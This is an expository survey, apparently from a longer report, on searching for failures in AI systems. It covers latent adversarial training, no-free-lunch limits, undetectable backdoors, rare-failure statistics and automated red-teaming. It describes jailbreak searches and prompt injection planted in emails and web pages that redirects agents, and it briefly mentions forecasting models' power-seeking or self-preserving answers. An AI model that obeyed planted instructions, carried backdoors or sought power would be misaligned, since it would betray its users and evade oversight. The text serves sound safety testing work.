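In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the method to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. They also used it to defend against classes of attack left out of the training. Neither use required examples of inputs that cause the failure. This is encouraging for preventing failures that nobody has thought of, although the researchers did know about the trojans and the attacks, even if the training did not use that knowledge.

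An input language of small changes to activations covers only some of the states that text can produce, because the changes reach only states near those that the training texts already produce. It also includes states that no text would ever produce, so the method may spend effort on failures that nobody could trigger. A harmful δ is a list of numbers, so although it may help developers repair the model, they can't tell from it which message would have caused the failure.

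Later work again relies partly on the designers' ideas. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted variant that aims the changes at particular harmful behaviours, which someone must first name. The improvement it reports also concerns refusal, and a developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests already has some idea of what those requests are.

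## Why can a search able to reach every input still miss the ones that matter?

A search with a complete input language can still take far too long to reach a failure. Let q again be the chance that a single draw produces a marked failure. If the draws are independent, the average number of draws needed, W, satisfies W = 1 + (1 − q)W, because the search always makes one draw and, with probability 1 − q, has to start again. So W = 1/q. The search has about a 63 per cent chance of finding a marked failure within 1/q draws, and about a 95 per cent chance within 3/q.

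Suppose one particular 20-token message makes the shop's chatbot promise a refund. A program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a 1 in 10^94 chance of writing it. A language model is much more likely to write it, because it gives higher probability to words that fit the preceding text. If the model gives each token in the message a probability of 1/4, the whole message has a probability of (1/4)^20, or about 10^-12. At 1/2 per token, the probability is about 10^-6.

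| Search distribution | q | Average wait at 1,000 runs a second | Wait for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token equally likely | 10^-94 | 3 × 10^83 years | 10^84 years |
| Model gives each token 1/4 | 10^-12 | 32 years | 95 years |
| Model gives each token 1/2 | 10^-6 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |

All three searches can produce the message, so the difference between them comes entirely from search bias. Most real failures have many triggering messages, whose probabilities add up, but even if 10^40 different strings triggered the failure, the uniform search would still need 10^54 draws on average.

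A tester can guard against a poor choice of search distribution by mixing several. If half the draws come from one distribution and half from another, the mixture's q is at least half that of the better one, so the expected wait is at most twice what it would be with the better one alone. With ten distributions in equal shares, the wait is at most ten times as long as with the best one, a small increase compared with the factor of a million between the last two rows. But the mixture helps only if at least one of its distributions favours the right messages.

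### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, if one counts only the distinct inputs they try.

An example with three messages, A, B and C, shows why. If a chatbot either fails or behaves on each message, there are eight possible chatbots. A tester who sends the messages in order finds the first failure on A for four of the eight, on B for two and on C for one, while the eighth never fails. Starting with C gives the same counts, and so does any rule that uses earlier results to choose the next unsent message, because exactly half of the chatbots that match the results so far fail on any given unsent message. Wolpert and Macready point out that, on this kind of average, a method that always moves uphill is no better at finding the summit than one that always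 moves downhill.

Real chatbots tend to treat similar messages alike. One that promises a refund for a broken kettle will probably promise one for a broken toaster too. If A and B are messages like these, and the chatbot always treats them alike, only four of the eight possible chatbots remain. Trying A and then C now finds a failure in every chatbot that has one, while trying B after A adds no information. The theorem no longer applies because the average doesn't include every possible chatbot.

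The tester does have to know about the pattern. Wolpert and Macready stress that the existence of structure is not by itself a reason to prefer one method to another, and a tester who wrongly paired A with C would go from A to B and gain nothing. This partly supports the argument from lost understanding, since people who know less about a system can build less into the search. But the theorem gives no estimate of how much they lose, and knowledge of the system's inner workings is only one kind of useful knowledge. For example, a tester can guess that kettles and toasters go together without reading a chatbot's activations.

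Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, goes from averages to a limit on the number of problems that suit a given search. Fix a search distribution and scatter k failing inputs at random among N. On average the search gives them p = k/N of its probability, just as uniform sampling would. The share of arrangements in which it gives them q_min or more therefore can't exceed

p/q_min

or the average would be higher than p. If one input in 10^12 fails, a given search reaches one success per million draws in at most a millionth of the arrangements. Searches that learn from feedback are no exception here, because Montañez counts every pairing of failures with feedback, including all those in which the feedback misleads.

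Critics of the earlier theorems objected that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible problems. Montañez replies that this limit is a count, so it holds whatever the real distribution is. That's correct, but a count of arrangements is a poor guide to how often testers encounter them. If failures tend to occur in familiar places, a search that suits only a millionth of all arrangements could suit nearly all of those testers face.

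Montañez also sets a minimum price for success, in bits of information:

q ≤ (I + D + 1)/log₂(1/p)

Here, I is the information the feedback carries about where the failures are, and D measures how far their likely locations depart from an even spread. When one input in 10^12 fails, the denominator is about 40, so a search that finds a failure on half its draws needs at least 19 bits from I and D together. A tester who knows where failures usually lie can exploit D. Scoring near misses lets a search exploit I even when nobody understands the system under test.

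In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) define bias towards a target as the gain in success rate over uniform sampling. They prove that a search without bias towards its target does no better than chance, and that the gains and losses over all targets of a given size add up to zero. When a language model writes the customers' messages, it makes fluent sentences more likely and random strings of tokens less likely than uniform sampling would. This bias can be very useful because customers seldom send random strings, and it harms the search only if one of those strings is the dangerous input.

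Montañez and colleagues cite McDermott's objection that such theorems matter little in practice because people tailor their algorithms to the problems they have. They reply that their results concern the proportion of problems a search succeeds on, not its average performance. For failure search, McDermott's point seems more important, as long as people know enough to tailor the search.

### Description length and universal search

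The no-free-lunch result also fails if simple problems are more likely than complicated ones. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) concerns one such case, in which a problem's likelihood depends on the length of its shortest description. This suggests a search that tries the simplest inputs first and needs no knowledge of the system.

The description length of a message is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. It depends on the programming language, though less than one might expect. Take two universal languages, meaning languages that can express any computation. Somebody can write an interpreter for the second in the first, and if this takes c bits, every program in the second language becomes a program in the first that is c bits longer. So

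length in the first language ≤ length in the second + c

and the same holds in the other direction, with an interpreter that runs the other way. If c is the longer of the two interpreters, the two lengths never differ by more than c, however long the message.

For measuring a long message, 30 bits hardly matter. For finding one, they matter a great deal. The computer scientist Leonid Levin, building on the work of Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff, devised a *universal search* that runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a share of the time proportional to 2^-l. If that program takes time T to produce a solution, and checking the solution takes T_v, the search needs at most about

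2^l × (T + T_v)

a formula that *Searching for Bobby Fisher* explains in a few lines. Suppose that running and checking take one second together. If the program is 10 bits long, the search takes about 17 minutes. In a language where the same program needs 40 bits, the search takes about 35,000 years, because 2^30 is roughly a billion.

Both searches are universal, and both are optimal in Levin's sense. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, describes Levin's search as at most a constant factor slower than any other fixed algorithm. The factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it grows exponentially with the length of that algorithm's program, and Trevisan studies whether that growth could be slower.

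This clarifies the premise that a search inherits its designers' concepts. A universal language can express concepts its designers never had, but those concepts may take more bits to describe. If a failure has a short description in terms of how an AI-designed system works, but one 30 bits longer in human terms, a search in human terms could take a billion times as long. The actual difference in length could be much smaller than c, which is only an upper limit, and the theory doesn't give a value of c for human and machine concepts. A tester who finds one such failure can add the new concept to the language, which makes related failures shorter to describe.

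Universal search also needs a checker, a procedure that tests whether a proposed solution is correct. For factoring a number, the checker multiplies the proposed factors together. In a failure search, it runs the chatbot on the proposed message and applies the failure definition. If the definition is the scan for "we will refund you", and the chatbot always writes "your money is on its way" instead, the search runs for ever. It also runs for ever on a chatbot with no faults, because it has no way to establish that no failure exists.

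### Triggers that no efficient search can find

In the examples so far, a tester with the right search distribution could have found the failure quickly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest trainer can keep everyone else from finding such a distribution. Their paper deals with classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company plants a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can get any loan application approved by altering it very slightly. A searcher without the key can query both this model and an honest version, but no efficient search will find even one application on which they disagree.

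In this case the input language is complete, and comparison with the honest model is an ideal definition of failure. Failures are also plentiful, since every application has one close by. A universal search would eventually run a program containing the key, but a random 256-bit key multiplies the search's running time by about 10^77.

The theorem assumes that someone planted the backdoor deliberately, that the searcher's computing time is limited to a polynomial in the size of the problem, and that nobody can forge a digital signature. Much of internet security also depends on that last assumption. This version of the theorem applies to any classifier, but only against searchers who run the model without looking inside it. For two particular training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger version that holds against a searcher who has the complete model and its training data,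 given further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

Nothing in the proof suggests that ordinary training produces such triggers by accident, and the proof doesn't cover chatbots or agents. A bank might also disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input can do this if the defender knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. The result would matter more if an AI system that trained others tried to hide something in them. But in the stronger version of the result, even complete knowledge of the trained model wouldn't reveal the backdoor, so this danger doesn't come from a loss of human understanding.

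### What an empty search shows

A tester who has made n independent draws and found no failure can still put a limit on q. The chance of n misses in a row is (1 − q)^n. If q were large, such a run of misses would be very unlikely, so the tester rejects any q that makes it less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is

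q ≈ 3/n

After a million clean runs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that q is below three in a million. (This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that q is that low. It means that if q were any higher, a million clean runs would happen less than one time in twenty.)

Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of three in a million would mean 3,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one failure a day takes three billion clean runs. If a failure must never happen, no number of clean runs is enough by itself.

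### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

A tester who has found many failures may want to know how likely the next run is to produce a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out an estimate for problems of this sort while breaking codes in the Second World War.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by n, the number of runs. Suppose that in a million runs, 20 kinds of failure turned up once each, and every other kind seen turned up more often. (Runs without a failure count as one more kind, which turned up many times.) Any one run would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 999,999 if its kind turned up just once. This is true of 20 runs, so the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind is 20/1,000,000, or one in 50,000.

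The algebra is short. If a run is of kind i with probability p_i, this kind turns up exactly once in n runs with probability n p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding over all kinds and dividing by n gives

expected value of (kinds seen once)/n = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The right-hand side is the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after n − 1 runs, which is nearly the same as after n. *Forking* (2026) applies this identity to language-model training to predict how often a familiar context will continue in an unfamiliar way. Its estimate tracked how novelty varied with how many times the context had appeared before, but was too low overall.

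The estimate can also be far less certain than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that needs no assumption about how common the different kinds are. With 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln 80/n)

which for a million runs is about 0.005, or 250 times the estimate itself. Typical errors are much smaller. Still, on this guarantee alone, the tester can be confident only that the chance of a new kind is below about one in 200.

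The estimate also combines all the unseen kinds of failure. One in 50,000 could mean two kinds with a chance of one in 100,000 each, or twenty million kinds with a chance of one in 10^12 each, and the estimate doesn't measure how harmful any of them would be. An estimate of zero also doesn't mean that no failures are left. A search that has found no failures has seen no kind exactly once, so its estimate is zero whether it has done ten runs or ten million. The 3/n limit is a better guide in that case.

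A tester who watches the estimate and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester looks. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was also tighter than a standard Good–Turing limit for a single look. The method requires a fixed distribution of inputs, a rule for deciding whether a run contains a failure, and a rule for deciding whether that failure is new. "New" could mean outside every category seen so far, unlike any earlier failure, or not covered by existing fixes. The choice can greatly change the estimate. If the 20 failures that turned up once were 20 wordings of the same false promise, counting them as one kind would reduce the estimate from 20 in a million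 to zero.

### A week of fuzzing

Software testers have tried these methods on far larger samples. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are left to find. Here, a species is a path through the program's code. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that web browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, and the estimated chance had fallen to about eight in ten million. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and no crashes.

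If no input has crashed the program yet, any crash will be a new species, so Böhme treats the chance of a new species as an upper limit on the chance of a crash. The 3/n rule gives a tighter upper limit, about 2.4 in a hundred million after 24 hours, if we ignore that AFL's draws aren't independent. The estimated chance of a new path is more useful for deciding when to stop. Without it, a tester might go by the time since the last new path, which is very erratic. After 24 hours AFL had found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait for another was about 15 minutes.

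AFL builds new inputs from old ones that reached new paths, so its search distribution changes as it runs, which can make coverage forecasts inaccurate. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. In Böhme's tests, the search distribution changed less as a run went on, and most of the later forecasts for this program were within a percentage point.

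The 5,408 paths are those AFL could reach from its starting files, and the program may have others. The crash detector also caught only memory errors, so the week-long run would still have reported no crashes if the library had decoded every photograph in the wrong colours.

### Forecasting a known failure

Jones and colleagues start with a failure the tester can already name, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and forecast how often it will occur among many more queries than anyone has tested. Even a query the model almost always refuses has a small chance of getting an answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. They measure it by asking the query many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. A test in which no query got an answer therefore still yields a small probability for each query, and some of these are much larger than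 others.

The largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the test gets bigger. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the forecasting rule, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 queries should therefore work about one time in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this rule to the ten highest values in a test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, allows three patterns for the extremes, and they assume the one that leads to this rule.

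To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, they were within a factor of ten of the right answer 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

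Many queries that each rarely work can together pose a high risk. If each of 100,000 queries has one chance in 100,000 of working, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them does. Jones and colleagues saw this effect in their data. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but they caution that such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

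The forecasting method used by Jones and colleagues assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the same rule identifies failures in both. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may put it to new uses, either of which could change the distribution. Most of their experiments on dangerous substances counted only one fixed sentence of instructions as a failure, so the same instructions in other words were not counted. Forecasts were also accurate in smaller experiments that searched the whole reply for a keyword, but these could still detect only words chosen in advance.

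Other methods aim at even rarer failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as impractical for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the copy gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original is a million times less likely to write each of those replies, the estimate for the original is one in ten million. This requires knowing how to make the copy misbehave in the relevant way, which is difficult for a failure nobody has thought of.

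Very small estimates are also hard to check. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that gave nearly the same results as direct sampling wherever both were practical. The paper claims accuracy only within that range, but testers most need estimates outside it.

### When users differ from the search

A search can be accurate about its own distribution and badly wrong about the people who will use the system. Let s(x) be the chance that the search sends message x, u(x) the chance that a user does, and f(x) the chance that the reply is a marked failure. The search estimates Σ s(x)f(x), but the shop wants to know Σ u(x)f(x). If no message is more than R times as likely to come from a user as from the search, then

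Σ u(x)f(x) ≤ R × Σ s(x)f(x)

and the limit after n clean runs rises from 3/n to 3R/n.

For example, one in 50 of the shop's customers might write in Portuguese, while only one in 10,000 of the search's messages is in Portuguese. If the customers' messages and the search's are otherwise alike, R is 200, and a million runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 600 in a million on the failure rate among customers, instead of three in a million. If the search never produces Portuguese, R is infinite and the runs set no limit. If an attacker has found one message that works and sends only that, R is 1/s(x) for that message, which is usually extremely large for a search over free text.

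Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose inputs are distributed differently from those in real use, but the tester has to know how the two distributions differ. A judge model can label most of the runs if someone supplies correct labels for some of them. If those labels came from the shop's scan for the four words "we will refund you", a million runs with no failures flagged would still show only that the chatbot rarely writes that phrase.

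## How narrow are the automated searches run on language models?

Search bias is easiest to measure by running several searches on the same model and applying one definition of failure to all the results, because any difference in what the searches find then comes from their inputs. Researchers have published several such comparisons, mostly of searches in which one language model writes the inputs for another.

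### Questions about being invisible

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a large model from the AI company DeepMind. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

In the simplest version, the question-writer received only the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and continued the list. Of the half a million questions it wrote, 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then used these results in three ways. They added earlier questions to the list as examples, strongly favouring the ones that had worked (a question rated 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one rated 0.1). They trained the writer further on the successful questions. They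 also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the writer more for questions with a higher estimated probability of drawing an offensive reply and makes it more likely to write the questions that earned high rewards.

At the most aggressive setting, questions generated with reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40 per cent of the time, over ten times the original rate. But 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" At a milder setting, the questions were roughly as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

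Other ways of training on successes can narrow a search too. *No Offense Taken* (2023) tried the same family of methods with a much smaller question-writer. With reinforcement learning, only about 4 per cent of replies were offensive. The most successful question-writer, which was simply trained on questions that had worked, got offensive replies 42 per cent of the time, but its questions were also the most alike.

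The fixation on invisibility came from the reward, not from a gap in the DeepMind researchers' understanding, since they could easily have listed other topics.

### Why a reward for success narrows a search

Suppose that a question about kettles makes the shop's chatbot promise a refund 99 per cent of the time, and one about lost parcels does so 90 per cent of the time. If the writer asks about kettles with probability p and parcels otherwise, its average success is

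0.99p + 0.90(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1. The best writer by this measure never mentions parcels, although they lead to a failure nine times in ten. With any number of questions, the average can't exceed the highest single success rate, so nothing is gained by variety. Training adds to the problem, because the writer gets rewards only for questions it actually tries, and an early success makes it try similar ones more often.

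Perez and colleagues knew about this danger and penalised the writer for moving too far from its earlier habits. Let p₀(x) be the chance of question x before reinforcement learning, p(x) the chance afterwards, and R(x) the reward. In an idealised form, training then maximises

Σ p(x)R(x) − β Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

p*(x) = p₀(x) e^(R(x)/β) / Z

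with Z chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute R(x) = β ln(Z p*(x)/p₀(x)) into the first expression, which becomes β ln Z − β Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p*(x)). The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*.

The reward in the DeepMind experiment was −ln(1 − r), where r is the estimated probability of offence. In the milder setting, the formula raises the probability of a question with r = 0.99 by a factor of 1,000 relative to that of a question that never offends. In the aggressive setting, the factor is about 46,000. Training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a modest cut in the penalty can make a varied search repetitive.

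p₀(x) also remains as a factor, which preserves much of the old distribution. If the original writer would have produced a question once in 10^12 attempts, multiplying its probability by 46,000 still leaves it below one in 20 million. The penalty preserves variety by keeping the search close to what the writer was already likely to produce.

### Rewards for being different

Another remedy is to reward novelty directly. Hong and colleagues (2024) added terms to the reward that penalise attacks resembling those in earlier batches. In the refund example, suppose a new kind of question earns a bonus of 0.20, which disappears once the writer has used that kind often. After many questions about kettles, another one earns 0.99, but a question about parcels earns 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10, so the writer gets a higher reward by switching.

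*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), separates the choice of goals from the search for ways to achieve them. A language model first generated many goals, each with a criterion for success. For one task, it received two examples and a request for 200 more. For another, it derived goals and criteria from about 5,000 requests in an existing dataset, written by people trying to provoke unsafe answers. A second model then learned by reinforcement learning to write attacks for these goals.

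The attacker made several attempts at each goal. A judge model checked whether the reply met that goal's criterion, and each attempt after the first earned more if it differed from the earlier ones. The reward for difference was

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

where similarity compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar lists. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks with different goals often used the same format, such as a satirical newspaper column. They therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that the reward depended on style and tactics. They also penalised length, because padding an attack with irrelevant text is an easy way to make it look different. Finally, they multiplied the separate rewards together, so that an attacker couldn't make up for a near-zero score on one by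 doing well on another.

The table gives their results for unsafe answers, with OpenAI's moderation classifier deciding every success. Higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Success | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
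| Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, rewarded for differing from past attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with difference measured by style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding success alone removed over nine-tenths of the original diversity, and the full method recovered more than half of it while still succeeding about four times in five. But these averages come from only three training runs per method, and the results varied a lot, especially for the older novelty reward. Beutel and colleagues add that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their measured diversity.

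Separating goals from attacks also worked less well than it appears from the table. When the researchers checked whether an attack had achieved its assigned goal, rather than produced any unsafe answer, success fell to 15 per cent for the single-attempt method and 3 per cent for the two that rewarded difference. The attackers had mostly learned to satisfy the general classifier and ignore their goals. In a separate experiment, where achieving the assigned goal was the only way to succeed, the attacker rewarded for differing from past attempts succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without training, and its attacks were nearly as diverse.

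### Working backwards from a failure

Instead of asking which message works best, a search can start from the failure and ask which messages probably led to it. For a prompt x and a target behaviour y, Bayes' rule gives

P(x given y) = P(x) × P(y given x) / P(y)

Suppose that one message in 100 complains about a broken kettle, and the chatbot promises a refund in reply to one in ten of these complaints. One message in 10,000 threatens legal action, and the chatbot promises a refund in reply to nine in ten of these threats. The probability that a message is a kettle complaint and gets a promise is then 1/1,000, and the probability that it is a legal threat and gets one is 9/100,000. A search that follows Bayes' rule will write about eleven kettle complaints for every legal threat, while a search rewarded only for success would stop writing kettle complaints.

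Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to approximate this distribution. They gave the target model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a million passages of web text, recorded how it continued each one, and trained an *investigator* model to recover the passage from its continuation. Next, they trained the investigator to prefer prompts more likely to produce the desired text. This caused the familiar collapse, with the investigator often just asking the target to repeat the text. The investigator's entropy, a measure of how widely it spread its probability over different prompts, fell from 0.90 to 0.40.

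To restore variety, Li and colleagues repeated the last stage several times, each time penalising prompts that earlier investigators were likely to write. Because this penalised requests for repetition, the next rounds produced other strategies, such as opening with a table of facts. A mixture of four such investigators had an entropy of 1.43, and its best prompts worked better than those of the collapsed investigator. For requests that a model should refuse, the mixture and the first round alone both succeeded 98 per cent of the time, but the mixture's entropy was about seven times as high. The mixture only approximates Bayes' rule, because the researchers gave more weight to success and less to ordinary text than the rule requires.

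The P(x) in the rule is the investigator's *prior*, which measures how plausible a prompt is before the target behaviour is taken into account. This prior comes from human writing. For refusals, the researchers first trained the investigator on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, which may include attacks that people had devised. To test whether this mattered, they replaced WildChat with UltraChat, a collection written entirely by machine. They then tried the same attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, which the investigator had trained against, and on models it had not trained against.

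| Model under attack | Success starting from human conversations | Success starting from synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system prompt | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

With feedback from the target, the investigator did equally well from either starting point. Without it, most of the success against GPT-4o and Claude disappeared. This suggests that the human text contained useful ideas that training against a single small model didn't replace. But there were only 50 test requests, so 26 per cent is 13 successes, and the two collections differ in other ways besides whether they contain human attacks.

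### When success and coverage disagree

*Coverage* is the share of a stated list of failure kinds or techniques for which a search finds at least one success. Suppose a list has ten techniques, one that works 90 per cent of the time and nine that each work 20 per cent of the time. A search that spends a hundred attempts on the best technique has an attack success rate of about 90 per cent but finds only one technique. A search that spends ten attempts on each technique has a success rate of about 27 per cent but finds about nine of the ten.

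Recent work on *prompt injection* shows the same conflict. An agent that reads an email or a web page may obey instructions that an attacker has planted there, as if they came from its user. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a two-part search for such weaknesses. The "explore" part looks for harmful consequences that the search hasn't yet achieved, and the "exploit" part verifies promising attacks and extends them to new settings. The paper defines a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and a place where the text is planted.

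The exploit part alone succeeded in 45.5 per cent of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the explore part alone succeeded in 40.0 per cent and found 81. The complete search succeeded in 52.4 per cent and found 96. The exploit-only search found fewer vulnerabilities partly because it could use only candidates from an initial survey of the agent. It is still a fair model of any search that only refines attacks it already has.

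The 96 vulnerabilities involve only six methods of injection, since moving the same method from a calendar to a mailbox counts as a new vulnerability. Two defences, PI-Guard and MELON, also ranked differently on success rate and coverage. PI-Guard reduced the success rate more, but MELON eliminated more distinct vulnerabilities, 18 against 12.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites this comparison to support its own search, which is designed for coverage. The search uses a published taxonomy of prompt injection with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes an attack for every sub-technique, then revises the failed attacks using a judge model's advice, stopping at the first success. The scenarios come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The agent in the table below runs on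 Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model.

| Search | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| Reworking one known attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| Library of strategies learned beforehand | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Sweep of the taxonomy, then reworking | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| Sweep of the taxonomy only | 24.4% | 26 of 34 |

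The second and fourth rows are the most directly comparable because both searches use the same program and attacking model. With 529 attempts per scenario, reworking one known attack broke 67 per cent of scenarios and the taxonomy sweep broke 43 per cent, but the sweep succeeded with eleven more techniques. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning was again very repetitive, using a claim of authority in more than 99 per cent of its successes. The three techniques that the full sweep missed each worked for at least one other attacker, so every technique in the taxonomy could break this agent, though no single search found them all.

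Writing attacks from a taxonomy and then scoring them with it risks some circularity. Damianakis and Psounis had a separate model label each successful attack without being told which search had produced it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, which narrowed the gap. With 98 successes each, the full sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, the strategy library 20.4 and the trained attacker 16.5. Diversity measures that don't use the taxonomy gave mixed results. On the full set of scenarios, the library matched the sweep under one embedding model and beat it under another, but the sweep was ahead under both on scenarios that the benchmark's standard attack couldn't break. Against a much more resistant model, Claude Haiku 5.5, each search had only four to six successes, too few to draw firm conclusions about coverage.

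Narrow searches can also make a model look safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis report a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an adaptive attacker broke 40 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts. The attacker broke 64 per cent when the testers restricted it to a single technique, which had also been available in the unrestricted search. Developers often train models on the attacks a search finds, so a narrow search can lead to a narrow defence. In another study they cite, adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

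### How designers' ideas enter a search

Human ideas enter a search distribution in several ways, including through the seed prompt. Perez and colleagues changed the heading of their list so that the question-writing model would ask for phone numbers, and 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. The change took very little work, but a person had to think of asking for phone numbers. Reworked attacks depend even more on their starting point. In the AgentDojo test, 99 per cent of the successful attacks reworked from one known attack kept at least one of its techniques.

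A search isn't always limited to what its seeds contain. Perez and colleagues listed 31 social groups, based largely on categories that US law protects, and had Gopher extend the list to 10,000. The chatbot was often offensive about white men and other majority groups, but spoke favourably of Jains and Sufi Muslims. The researchers had defined the kind of failure as offensive remarks about a group, but they hadn't guessed which groups the chatbot would treat worst.

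Training text has a wider and less visible influence. Perez and colleagues warn that the model that writes the questions picks up biases from its training data, so it writes about some topics and groups of people more than others. To counter this, they generated hundreds of thousands of questions, which helps with uncommon topics but not with ones the model almost never mentions.

A list of strategies narrows a search more explicitly. The search built by He and colleagues gets a list of injection methods, some standard and some tailored to the agent. Its instructions forbid the exploit part to invent methods. The explore part may invent consequences, but only ones in which the agent uses a tool to change something, so it can't propose a new kind of harm that consists only of a bad answer. The search also gets a map of the agent's tools and data sources, and its success rate fell to zero without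 the map. Making the map requires detailed knowledge of what the agent can read and do, but not of how the underlying model works internally.

A taxonomy is a more systematic list of techniques, which makes gaps easier to see. Coverage of a taxonomy is also harder to inflate than a diversity score based on wording. An attacker can raise a wording-based score by changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening, but these changes don't increase coverage because the technique stays the same. However, coverage doesn't count techniques that are missing from the taxonomy.

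Damianakis and Psounis give an inequality for tests that omit some classes of attack. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the model withstands the best available attack of class c. If C contains all the classes and a test covers only those in S, then

lowest R_c in S ≥ lowest R_c in C

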